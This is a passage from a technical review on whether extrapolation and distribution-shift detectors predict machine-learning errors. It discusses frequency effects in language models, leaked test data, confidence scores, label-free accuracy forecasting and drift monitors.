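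Models can also do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 had to decode a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. The rule for each task is the same however likely the answer is, so a system that followed the rule would do equally well on likely and unlikely answers.

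The probability of the input had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences instead of decoding them, it was 21% accurate on likely sentences and 11% accurate on unlikely ones. Detectors that examine only the input are little help in predicting which coded messages GPT-4 will get wrong, because a coded message looks like a jumble of letters whether the original sentence was common or strange.

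GPT-4 also did better on common versions of a task, such as decoding a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in web text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

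Reinforcement learning reduced these effects in o1 without removing them. McCoy and colleagues found in 2024 that o1's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. But o1 scored about the same on common and rare versions of five tasks. For example, it was 100% accurate at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% accurate with the second letters. A model that gets nearly everything right makes too few errors for frequency, or anything else, to predict. When the researchers made two of the tasks harder, o1 again did better on the common versions.

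### Frequency effects in recent models

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training text to test whether frequency causes errors. They trained small models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in the OLMo-2 corpus, but Brazil is about 15 times larger.

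The researchers fitted a formula at many points during training to predict a model's answers from three facts: which name was more frequent, which came first in the question and which country was actually larger. They checked how much worse the formula did without each fact. When solved comparisons made up 0.1% of the training text, the models at first favoured the more frequent name, then a particular position in the question, and finally the right answer. With 0.01% or less, the models never learned to compare the countries.

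The researchers then altered the text so that every country appeared about equally often. The early preference for frequent names became much weaker, which shows that uneven frequencies had caused it. With ordinary text, the preference faded, but even late in training the models were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name. OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained without any added comparisons, went through the same phases in the same order, although some phases were missing for some tasks.

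A detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably miss these errors. Brazil appears 67 million times in the corpus, so the question contains nothing unfamiliar. The early models answered incorrectly because one familiar name was more common than the other.

### Step-by-step reasoning on new combinations

Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of secret data by training models from scratch on a small artificial language. Its words are strings of letters that can be changed by two operations. One shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write out each step.

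When the test used the same pairs of operations as training, every solution was completely correct. The researchers also trained models on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth, moving the first letter twice. Only 0.01% of these solutions were correct, although the models had practised moving letters in other combinations. All the written steps were correct, but almost all the final answers were wrong.

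A different test gave the opposite result. Models that had learned to shift and then move were tested on moving and then shifting, which was also an unfamiliar order. None of their written steps were right, but all of their final answers were, because the two operations happen to give the same result in either order.

Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit on average error. If the loss on each question is between 0 and 1, then with enough training examples

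average test loss ≤ average training loss + 2 × (distance between the two distributions).

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of questions. Once it reaches 0.5, the limit is at least 1 and rules out no level of error. Like the earlier limit based on distance from the nearest training point, this limit allows errors to grow but doesn't imply that they will.

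The experiments are strong evidence that step-by-step reasoning can fail on small changes, because the researchers knew exactly what was in the training data. They are weaker evidence about models trained on trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the artificial tasks gave similar trends. But the models quickly learned to handle previously unseen combinations when these made up 0.015% of the extra training data. A web-scale corpus could easily contain a few examples of a problem that seems new to us.

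### Similar text, different difficulty

If familiarity were the main cause of success, models would do best on the benchmarks that most resemble their training text. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, tested this on BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of multiple-choice tasks. They used three models of up to 7 billion parameters and six measures of similarity, including perplexity, overlap of word pairs and embedding similarity.

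None of the 30 correlations between similarity and accuracy was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The two strongest (−0.67 and −0.64) were in the expected direction, with Flan-T5, the best model, doing better on tasks whose word pairs were distributed more like those in its corpus. With so few tasks, the study could have missed a moderate effect. But the similarity measures also weren't significantly correlated with each other, so an input that is familiar by one measure may be unfamiliar by another.

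Yauney and colleagues found that the questions a model answered correctly weren't consistently closer to a training document than the ones it got wrong. They did find a clear relationship when they translated the same task into other languages, which made the text less like the mostly English corpus and lowered accuracy.

They suggest that similarity to the training text fails to predict performance across tasks because it doesn't measure difficulty. One task was to decide whether a forum post was about bicycles or theoretical computer science, and another was to decide whether someone had written a post before or after noon. The posts were about equally similar to the training text in both tasks, but the model did no better than guessing on the second.

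*LMD3* (2024) responded that the right measure of training-data density could still explain much of the variation in performance. Kim and colleagues support this for a fixed benchmark. Instead of comparing different benchmarks with one corpus, they trained new models on different corpora and compared them on the same benchmark. Their measure is the *unigram cross-entropy*:

cross-entropy = −[Q(w₁) log₂ P(w₁) + Q(w₂) log₂ P(w₂) + …],

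where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the share in the corpus. If every benchmark word became twice as common in the corpus, the cross-entropy would fall by one bit.

For models with 3.4 billion parameters, this measure correctly ordered three corpora by model accuracy on all eight benchmarks shown. The researchers then ranked documents by how well they matched the words in seven target benchmarks, and trained models on equal amounts of text from the top 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. In one corpus, average accuracy on the targets rose by about 14 points per bit, with a nearly perfect correlation across the five levels. Average accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend.

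These results fit with Yauney's translated tasks, where difficulty also stayed fixed. Kim and colleagues' scoring method may strengthen the effect. They counted the option to which a model gave the highest probability as its answer, rather than having it write one, and word frequencies directly affect those probabilities.

### Removing similar images from CLIP's training data

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) examines whether CLIP recognises sketches and paintings only because it trained on very similar ones. Researchers call test sets such as ImageNet-Sketch out-of-distribution because they differ from ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP trained on hundreds of millions of web images, which may include similar sketches.

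They first compared each test image with its closest training image, using another CLIP model's representations. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches with no close match, and up to 69% of those with nearly identical matches. Similarity therefore predicted accuracy well for groups of images.

They then removed the matches and retrained CLIP from scratch:

1. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
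2. They removed every web image that was more similar to the test image than that.
3. They trained a new CLIP model on what was left, together with ImageNet's own training images.

| Training images removed | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| None, out of 201 million | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| 8.3 million similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| 5.7 million similar to ImageNet-R | 46.9% | 69.5% |
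| 12.4 million similar to any of six test sets | 44.1% | 67.9% |

After the removal, ImageNet-Sketch was no closer to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet's. CLIP still got 45% of the sketches right, while a model trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to get about 14%. Distance to the nearest training image can't explain this difference of about 30 points, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues attribute to the size and diversity of CLIP's training data.

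Sketches were still partly familiar after the removal. For a test sketch of a dog, the training data no longer included similar sketches of dogs, but it still included sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. CLIP may have combined what it learned from each, though the study leaves that open.

### Leaked test questions

Test questions often end up in training data because people post benchmarks online and developers collect text from the web. A model may then have memorised the answer to a question that looks new to the person testing it. Unlike a shortcut, a memorised answer helps only with that question and close copies of it.

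Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions that everyone believes are new, but 300 were in the training data. If a model gets 90% of the leaked questions and 50% of the others right, its score is 62%. Someone who used this score to forecast accuracy on new questions would overestimate it by 12 points, and might conclude that novelty hardly affects the model.

Test images that leak into the training data don't always affect accuracy much. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch test images in CLIP's web data, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. Even if CLIP recognised all of these images only because of the copies, they would account for about 3 percentage points of its accuracy. By contrast, 2.7% of the images in ImageNet's own validation set, which researchers treat as familiar, had near copies in ImageNet's training set, and 0.1% had them in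 the web data.

A common check for leaked text is to search the corpus for long word sequences from the test, and Kim and colleagues used sequences of 13 words. This check requires access to the corpus, and it can miss a question that someone has translated or reworded.

### ARC-AGI-3

Designing puzzles that are unlike anything online can limit leaks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that when the set launched in March 2026, humans could solve all of the puzzles and the leading models scored under 1%. A forecast that models would fail because the puzzles were new would have been right.

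By November it would have been wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The models had changed much more than the puzzles. Developers may have trained the newer models on similar puzzles, which would have made ARC-AGI-3 less novel to them, or the models may have become better at working out unfamiliar rules. We can't tell which from the scores alone. But novelty can't explain the 30-point gap between Astra's two scores, because the model was the same in both runs. Anyone who uses novelty to forecast performance has to test the forecast again for each model and setup.

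### Proofs that no training text contained

A proof of an open problem can't be in the training data, because nobody has written it yet. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Scott Aaronson says a computer has checked the proof and human experts have understood it.

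This rules out the idea that language models can only repeat answers they have seen, but parts of the task may still have been familiar. Mathematical papers and textbooks contain definitions, theorems and methods of proof, which a model could combine in a long new sequence to reach a new result.

We also can't infer from successful proofs how often models fail on open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. We don't know how many attempts failed on the other 68. Predicting failure on all 100 would have been right about most of them so far but would have missed some of the most important successes. We often don't need such forecasts in mathematics, because a proof checker can establish whether a finished proof is correct.

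### Corpus counts and token probabilities

We could predict which answers are wrong by counting how often the words in a question occur in the training corpus, or by using the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on three sets of questions, using models whose training corpus is public. Two sets relied on the model's own knowledge, while the third, CoQA, supplied a passage containing the answer.

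The average log-probability of the answer was consistently the best single predictor of whether it was right. Counts of word sequences in the question had an AUROC of about 0.6 on the two knowledge tests and didn't predict accuracy on CoQA. Very common answers were often wrong, perhaps because the model had defaulted to a stock phrase.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers to recognise wrong answers in a sample where half were wrong. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

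| Questions | Answer probability, single threshold | Answer probability, decision tree | Decision tree with counts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA | 69.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% |

Adding counts improved results by 1 or 2 points on two of the tests. The gain was larger on NQ-Open, but the results there varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 13 points. The last column also includes the probability of the question, so the counts may not account for all of the improvement.

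Min and colleagues argue the opposite. Their system, QuCo-RAG, decides when a language model should look something up. It searches before the model answers if the names in the question are rare in the corpus. It also checks each sentence the model writes, and searches again if the sentence connects two names that never occur near each other in the corpus. In one example, a model confidently named the wrong director for a film, and the check caught the error because that director and the film never appeared together.

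On one set of questions that require several facts, QuCo-RAG raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to 41.7%, compared with 29.7% for the best rival method. It also worked for models with secret training data, using a public corpus as a partial substitute. With OLMo-2's corpus, it improved GPT-5-chat's accuracy on the same questions by 8.7 points.

These gains don't show that counts predict errors better than confidence does, because QuCo-RAG differs from the other methods in what it searches for as well as when. In three of the six main comparisons, the best of the other methods ran one search at the start and didn't use confidence. Still, checking whether two names occur together is closer to checking the claim itself than counting word sequences is, which may explain why it worked better than Zhang's counts. The check is mainly informative when the names never appear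 together, since two names can appear together in a text that doesn't support the claim.

### Stated confidence

We can also ask a model how sure it is. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared several confidence scores on the answers of a model with 2 billion parameters. The model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as guessing. The average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.80, but averaging over everything the model wrote, including formatting, lowered this to 0.64. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state did best, with an AUROC of about 0.88.

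The stated confidence was closer to the true accuracy than the trained classifier's score was, with an average gap of 0.07 compared with 0.22. But a model that is right 80% of the time can achieve a small gap by always saying it is 80% sure, which doesn't help identify the wrong answers. This model used only eight different confidence values across 10,705 answers. About 98% of the answers came from one dataset where a passage contains the answer, so the ranking of the scores may differ on other datasets.

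Larger models have similar problems. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on short factual questions. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.55 for predicting whether its answer was right, and 0.75 for predicting whether it would decline to answer when allowed to. A score based on token probabilities was a better but still weak predictor of right answers, with an AUROC of 0.62. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 200 questions to 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models did better than the human tester, but several did worse than random guessing with suitably low confidence.

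A separate detector can be much better than a model's own confidence at identifying unfamiliar concepts. In *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026), a detector separated concepts that the researchers had taught a system from ones they hadn't, some of them invented, with an AUROC of 0.97. The model's stated confidence reached 0.62, and the probability it gave to "yes, I know" scored 0.29, worse than guessing, because it answered yes for invented concepts. Recognising that a concept is invented can prevent an error, as recognising a new class can in image recognition. But the researchers didn't test whether the detector could predict wrong answers about real concepts.

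Confidence can also become less useful when the questions change. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a model trained to predict news events. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.76 on its usual test questions, but only 0.59 on questions from Al Jazeera, an unfamiliar source.

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. Before this training, the models' stated confidence was essentially unrelated to that probability (correlation 0.04). Afterwards, the correlation on held-out topics was 0.73.

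On questions close to the training topics, the new confidence scores followed accuracy. On more distant questions, they followed *consistency*, which measures how strongly a model favours one option over the others:

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, including the right one. Its consistency is 0.88, although it will almost always be wrong. A score that follows consistency would call this answer safe.

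One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained on some medical topics and tested on others. Its confidence scores correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. In arithmetic, where the test topics were closer to the training topics, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.99. Distance from the training questions therefore helped show when a confidence score would miss confident mistakes, though it couldn't by itself show which answers were wrong.

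## Can detectors forecast accuracy on a whole new dataset?

Forecasting a model's accuracy on a whole dataset is easier than forecasting single errors. On corrupted or freshly collected photographs, several methods come within a few percentage points of the true accuracy without any labels. They can be off by 10 points or more when the new data contain kinds of objects missing from training. Adding a distance check to a confidence-based forecast usually makes it more accurate, and this is the clearest case of extrapolation detection improving a forecast.

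### Why averages are easier

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right about each of 1,000 inputs. Its accuracy on the batch will very probably fall between 77.5% and 82.5%, even though we can't say which 200 or so inputs it will get wrong.

A forecast of accuracy on a whole dataset can be right even when many of the guesses about individual inputs are wrong. If a detector correctly flags 80 errors, wrongly flags 120 correct answers, and misses 120 other errors, the share it flags still equals the error rate because the false alarms and misses cancel out. But averaging can't remove a mistake that affects all the inputs. If the true chance of a right answer is 60%, a forecast of 80% stays 20 points too high however large the dataset is.

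### The same inputs fit many accuracies

Suppose a model predicts that two of four new patients are ill and two are healthy. We don't have their diagnoses. Each patient could be ill or healthy, so there are 16 possible sets of diagnoses.

| Patients the model is right about | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Sets of diagnoses | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

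The patients' measurements and the model's answers are the same in all 16 cases, so any forecast based on them must also be the same, and it can be exactly right in at most six cases. More patients wouldn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that extra unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of how often each input occurs, but can't be used to tell which labelling rule applies.

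*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that labelled training data and unlabelled new data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if our assumptions about the shift determine P(Y|X) there. So no single method can work for every kind of shift.

Different assumptions can even disagree about whether accuracy will rise or fall. Suppose a model predicts illness whenever a blood test is positive, and is right about 75 of 100 patients at its original hospital:

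| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 45 | 5 |
| Healthy | 20 | 30 |

At a new hospital, 80% of tests are positive instead of 65%. Under covariate shift, a positive test still means a 45/65 chance of illness and a negative test a 30/35 chance of health, so reweighting the old results predicts an accuracy of 0.8 × 45/65 + 0.2 × 30/35, or about 73%. But illness may instead have become more common, while ill and healthy patients each test positive as often as before. This is called *label shift*, and it implies that 80% of the new patients are ill and that accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%. The new test results fit both explanations equally well.

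Most methods for estimating performance assume covariate shift, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026).

### Setting a confidence threshold

Garg and colleagues proposed a simple method called *average thresholded confidence*:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled, familiar inputs held out of training.
2. Set a confidence threshold so that the share of these inputs below it equals the error rate.
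3. Use the share of new inputs below the same threshold as the forecast of the new error rate.

Suppose a model gets eight of ten held-out photographs right, with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55. Two answers fall below a threshold of 0.75, the same as the number of errors, though they may not be the wrong answers. On ten new photographs, the confidences are 0.99, 0.96, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.52. Five are below 0.75, so the predicted accuracy is 50%.

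Other methods give quite different forecasts for the same photographs. Average confidence, used directly as the forecast, gives 78%. *Difference of confidences* subtracts the fall in average confidence, about 8 points, from the known accuracy of 80%, which gives 72%.

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on images, text and satellite photographs. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and true accuracy. In the "Disagreement" method, the predicted error rate is the share of inputs on which two similarly trained models differ.

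| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Living-17, same kinds of animal | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

In Living-17, the model sorts animals into broad categories, and the last row shows the sub-class shift described earlier. The threshold still gave the best forecast, but it was off by 11 points, which could be enough to miss a serious failure.

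Garg and colleagues proved that a threshold chosen on familiar data also works on new data in a simple model with one genuine cue and one shortcut, when the only change is how often the shortcut agrees with the label. If the genuine cue also covers a narrower range in the new data, the method can overestimate accuracy.

### Agreement between models

In 2021, Miller and colleagues plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. On several benchmarks the points fell almost exactly on a line, a pattern they called *accuracy-on-the-line*. With the line's slope and intercept, we could predict a new model's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data.

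The pattern has important exceptions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports an R² of 0.998 for satellite photographs, but 0.74 for wildlife cameras in new places and 0.26 for tissue slides from new hospitals. It also cites later work that found curved lines and even negative correlations. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which looks for such lines in tabular data, warns of spurious predictions when models train on uncurated text embeddings.

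Fitting the line also takes labels from the new data, which are exactly what we lack. Baek and colleagues found a way around this. They measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, which needs no labels, and plotted agreement on new data against agreement on familiar data. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same one:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b.

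Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, which makes the line straighter. For CIFAR-10 photographs with added fog, the agreement line had a slope a of 0.870 and an intercept b of −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on clear photographs has a position of 1.645. For that network, the agreement line gives a position of 1.19 in fog, or 88% accuracy, and the line fitted to true accuracies gives 87%.

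On eight datasets where the line held, a refined version of this method did slightly better overall than thresholded confidence, with average gaps of 0.3 to 3.9 points. On tissue slides, where the line didn't hold, its gap was 5.5 points, compared with 11.9 for thresholded confidence.

The method's main advantage is that we can tell without labels when it is likely to fail. If the agreement points don't form a line, the accuracy points probably don't either. The method needs at least three networks, though saved copies from a single training run can be enough. It doesn't work for random forests or the other kinds of model that Baek and colleagues tried, because the agreement and accuracy lines differ for those models.

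The method can't detect every failure. If the definition of glioblastoma changed, networks trained on the old definition would still agree with each other just as often, so the method would forecast no loss of accuracy.

### Distance between datasets

The most direct way to forecast accuracy on a whole dataset with a detector is to measure the share of inputs it accepts as familiar. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested this with 50 radar-image classifiers. It compared each classifier's accuracy with the share of images that a nearest-neighbour detector accepted. The correlation was statistically significant on only one of four datasets, where it was weak (0.30 to 0.36). The share of accepted images was therefore of little use for predicting which classifier would do best.

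Another approach is to collect several labelled datasets with known shifts, measure how far each is from the training data, and fit a line that predicts accuracy from distance. That line may not hold for other shifts. Garg and colleagues fitted one using the difference of confidences as the distance, on corrupted and re-collected photographs of the familiar kinds of animal in Living-17. On new kinds of animal, the line reduced the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but thresholded confidence had a gap of only 10.2 points without a fitted line.

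*Confidence optimal transport* measures the distance between the model's answers on new data and the labels in the familiar data. If half of the familiar labels are "cat" but the model is certain that 70% of new photographs show cats, at least 20% of its answers would have to change to restore the old balance, so the method predicts an error rate of at least 20%. This is reasonable if half of the new photographs show cats, but wrong if 70% do. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), most forecasts from a similar transport-based estimate were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. The estimate's error also grew less than that of average confidence as the mix of predicted labels moved away from the training mix.

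### Adding a distance check to confidence

Confidence-based methods tend to overestimate accuracy under natural shifts because networks can be confidently wrong about inputs far from their training data. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) adds a distance check to correct for this.

They represented each image by the features in the network's last inner layer and averaged its distances to the 25 nearest training images. They set a distance cut-off at the 99th percentile of this average among held-out familiar images, separately for each class with enough examples. They counted the network's answer on a new image as correct only if its confidence was above the threshold and the image's average distance was below the cut-off. In the earlier example, five of ten new photographs passed the confidence threshold. If one of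 those five is too far from the training data, the predicted accuracy falls from 50% to 40%.

Roschewitz and Glocker tested between 18 and 259 models on each of 13 tasks. The distance check reduced the average gap for thresholded confidence by a median of 30%. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

| Shift | Thresholded confidence | With distance check | Confidence optimal transport |
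|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet to sketches | 6.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Tissue slides from new hospitals | 6.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 18.0 | 14.5 | 19.0 |
| Photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 46.0 | 26.2 | 12.6 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 49.5 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 7.2 | 9.1 | 7.7 |

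The check helped most with the largest shifts and little with corrupted photographs, where confidence already worked well. It also reduced the gap by a median of 13% for forecasts based on disagreement between two models. It made the forecast worse for wildlife cameras. Roschewitz and Glocker explain that the cut-offs were unsuitable because some animals were missing from the held-out familiar images.

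When they also gave each class its own confidence threshold, the median improvement fell to 13%, and the check slightly increased the gap on three of the four tasks with natural shifts in wildlife, satellite and microscope images. Better thresholds may therefore provide some of the same benefit as the check.

The check can only lower a forecast, so some of the improvement could come from making optimistic forecasts less optimistic, whichever inputs it rejects. Some evidence suggests that the choice of inputs matters. On the tissue slides, the region of feature space that the familiar images barely covered contained an extremely high proportion of errors. Nearest-neighbour distance also worked better overall than Mahalanobis distance. Comparing the check with rejecting the same number of inputs at random would show more clearly how much distance contributes.

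### Which methods hold up across shifts?

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies on each dataset. A method that ranks the models correctly gets a correlation of 1, even if every forecast is 30 percentage points too high. The results are therefore more useful for choosing between models than for deciding whether a model is accurate enough to use.

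| Shifted dataset | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement-on-the-line | Thresholded transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet, collected again | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Objects on new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| New artistic styles (DomainNet) | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
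| Tissue slides from new hospitals | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Faces, worst subgroup (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| Chest X-rays, worst subgroup | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | −0.85 |
| **Datasets with a correlation above 0.7** | **19 of 29** | **5 of 29** | **20 of 29** | **18 of 29** |

Thresholded confidence did nearly as well as agreement-on-the-line, which needs many models. How a method uses confidence matters a lot, since another confidence-based method, the difference of average confidences, scored above 0.7 on only five datasets. The other strong method checks whether a model keeps its answer after a slight change to the input.

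Most methods worked on new backgrounds and on corrupted images, which earlier papers had relied on heavily. Yu and colleagues suggest that the new backgrounds were easy because they change P(X) much more than P(Y|X).

The methods did worst on subgroups that contradict a shortcut. In CelebA, most people with blond hair in the training photographs are women, so models confidently mislabel blond men as not blond. Yu and colleagues made these tests deliberately harsh by choosing the subgroups on which models do worst. The failure disappeared when they tested single categories of object, with no strong shortcut involved, so small subgroups alone weren't the cause.

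### Alarms for harmful shifts

Often we only need to know whether accuracy has fallen, not its exact value. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats a shift as harmful when it raises the model's expected loss too far above its level under normal conditions. A good monitor should ignore all other shifts, however unusual the inputs look.

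*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor that looks for disagreement within a single network. D3M gives the last layer a range of plausible outputs, samples many sets of answers from that range, and finds the set that differs most from the network's usual answers. It raises an alarm if the share of differing answers in that set is unusually high compared with batches of familiar data.

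CIFAR-10.1 is a useful test because its photographs closely resemble CIFAR-10's but networks are less accurate on them. With batches of 50 photographs, a monitor called D3M detected the shift 74% of the time, while a version of Mahalanobis distance detected it only 4% of the time. D3M also rarely raised false alarms on later hospital records, where a model that predicts deaths within 14 days had lost little or no accuracy. Its results were less stable on small batches of heart-disease patients.

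*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces another monitor, CALD, for models that learn a new table of data from examples in their input, without retraining. CALD briefly retrains the model's last layers to contradict its original answers on the new batch while still answering some labelled familiar examples correctly. If the new batch is familiar too, these aims conflict and the loss on the labelled examples stays high. CALD flags the batch when that loss is unusually low.

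They tested 14 datasets and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. The table averages their results over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD, with the model TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 86% | 14% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 13% |

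Nearest-neighbour distance caught most harmful shifts largely because it raised an alarm for almost everything. On one dataset about people's incomes, it raised an alarm every time, even though the model's accuracy had risen by 9 points. Simple confidence caught as many harmful shifts as CALD, with somewhat more false alarms. The comparison may favour CALD, since the researchers used known shifted data to choose its learning rate for each dataset. Two of the shifts counted as harmless lowered accuracy by more than 4 points, so an alarm for those would be reasonable.

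No monitor that looks only at features can perfectly separate harmful from harmless shifts. For example, the straight-boundary model from the hospital example is wrong only about patients whose two measurements add up to between 5 and 6. If many patients' sums move from 2 to 8, the inputs look very different but the model's accuracy stays the same. If a tenth of patients' sums move from 6.5 to 5.5, the inputs hardly change but accuracy falls by 10 points.

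## When is an extrapolation detector worth using?

An extrapolation detector's value depends on how we use its flags. If we reject flagged inputs, the model must be wrong about enough of them to justify the lost answers, and the detector should find errors that we would miss by rejecting low-confidence answers. If we use the flags to decide when to retest the model, they can be useful even while its answers are still right.

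### The cost of a rejection

Suppose a hospital can either accept a model's answer about a scan or refer the scan to a radiologist. Accepting a flagged answer costs, on average, the chance that it is wrong times the cost of an error. Rejecting it therefore pays when

P(error | flag) × cost of an error > cost of a rejection.

The first term is the flag's precision. The perfect detector of shifted inputs described earlier had a precision of 20%, so it is worth using only if an error costs more than five times as much as a referral.

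There is also an upper limit. The model in that example was wrong about 6% of the unflagged inputs. If an error costs more than about 17 referrals, it pays to refer those inputs too, and the flag no longer affects the decision. A flag is useful for rejecting answers only when

error rate without a flag < cost of a rejection / cost of an error < error rate with a flag.

A detector with nearly the same error rate on both sides is useful for almost nobody, however well it recognises unfamiliar inputs.

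Radiologists make mistakes too. If the radiologist would be wrong about 5% of the flagged scans, referring 100 of them prevents 15 errors, instead of the 20 that a perfect radiologist would prevent. Referral is then worthwhile only if an error is at least 6.7 times as bad as a referral.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

A real detector flags some familiar inputs, so its precision, unlike a perfect detector's, depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose it flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Suppose also that the model is wrong about 6% of familiar inputs, 20% of shifted inputs and all inputs from new classes, and that within each group the flags are unrelated to the errors. The table gives the flag's precision and, in brackets, how many times as bad as a rejection an error must be before rejecting flagged inputs is worthwhile.

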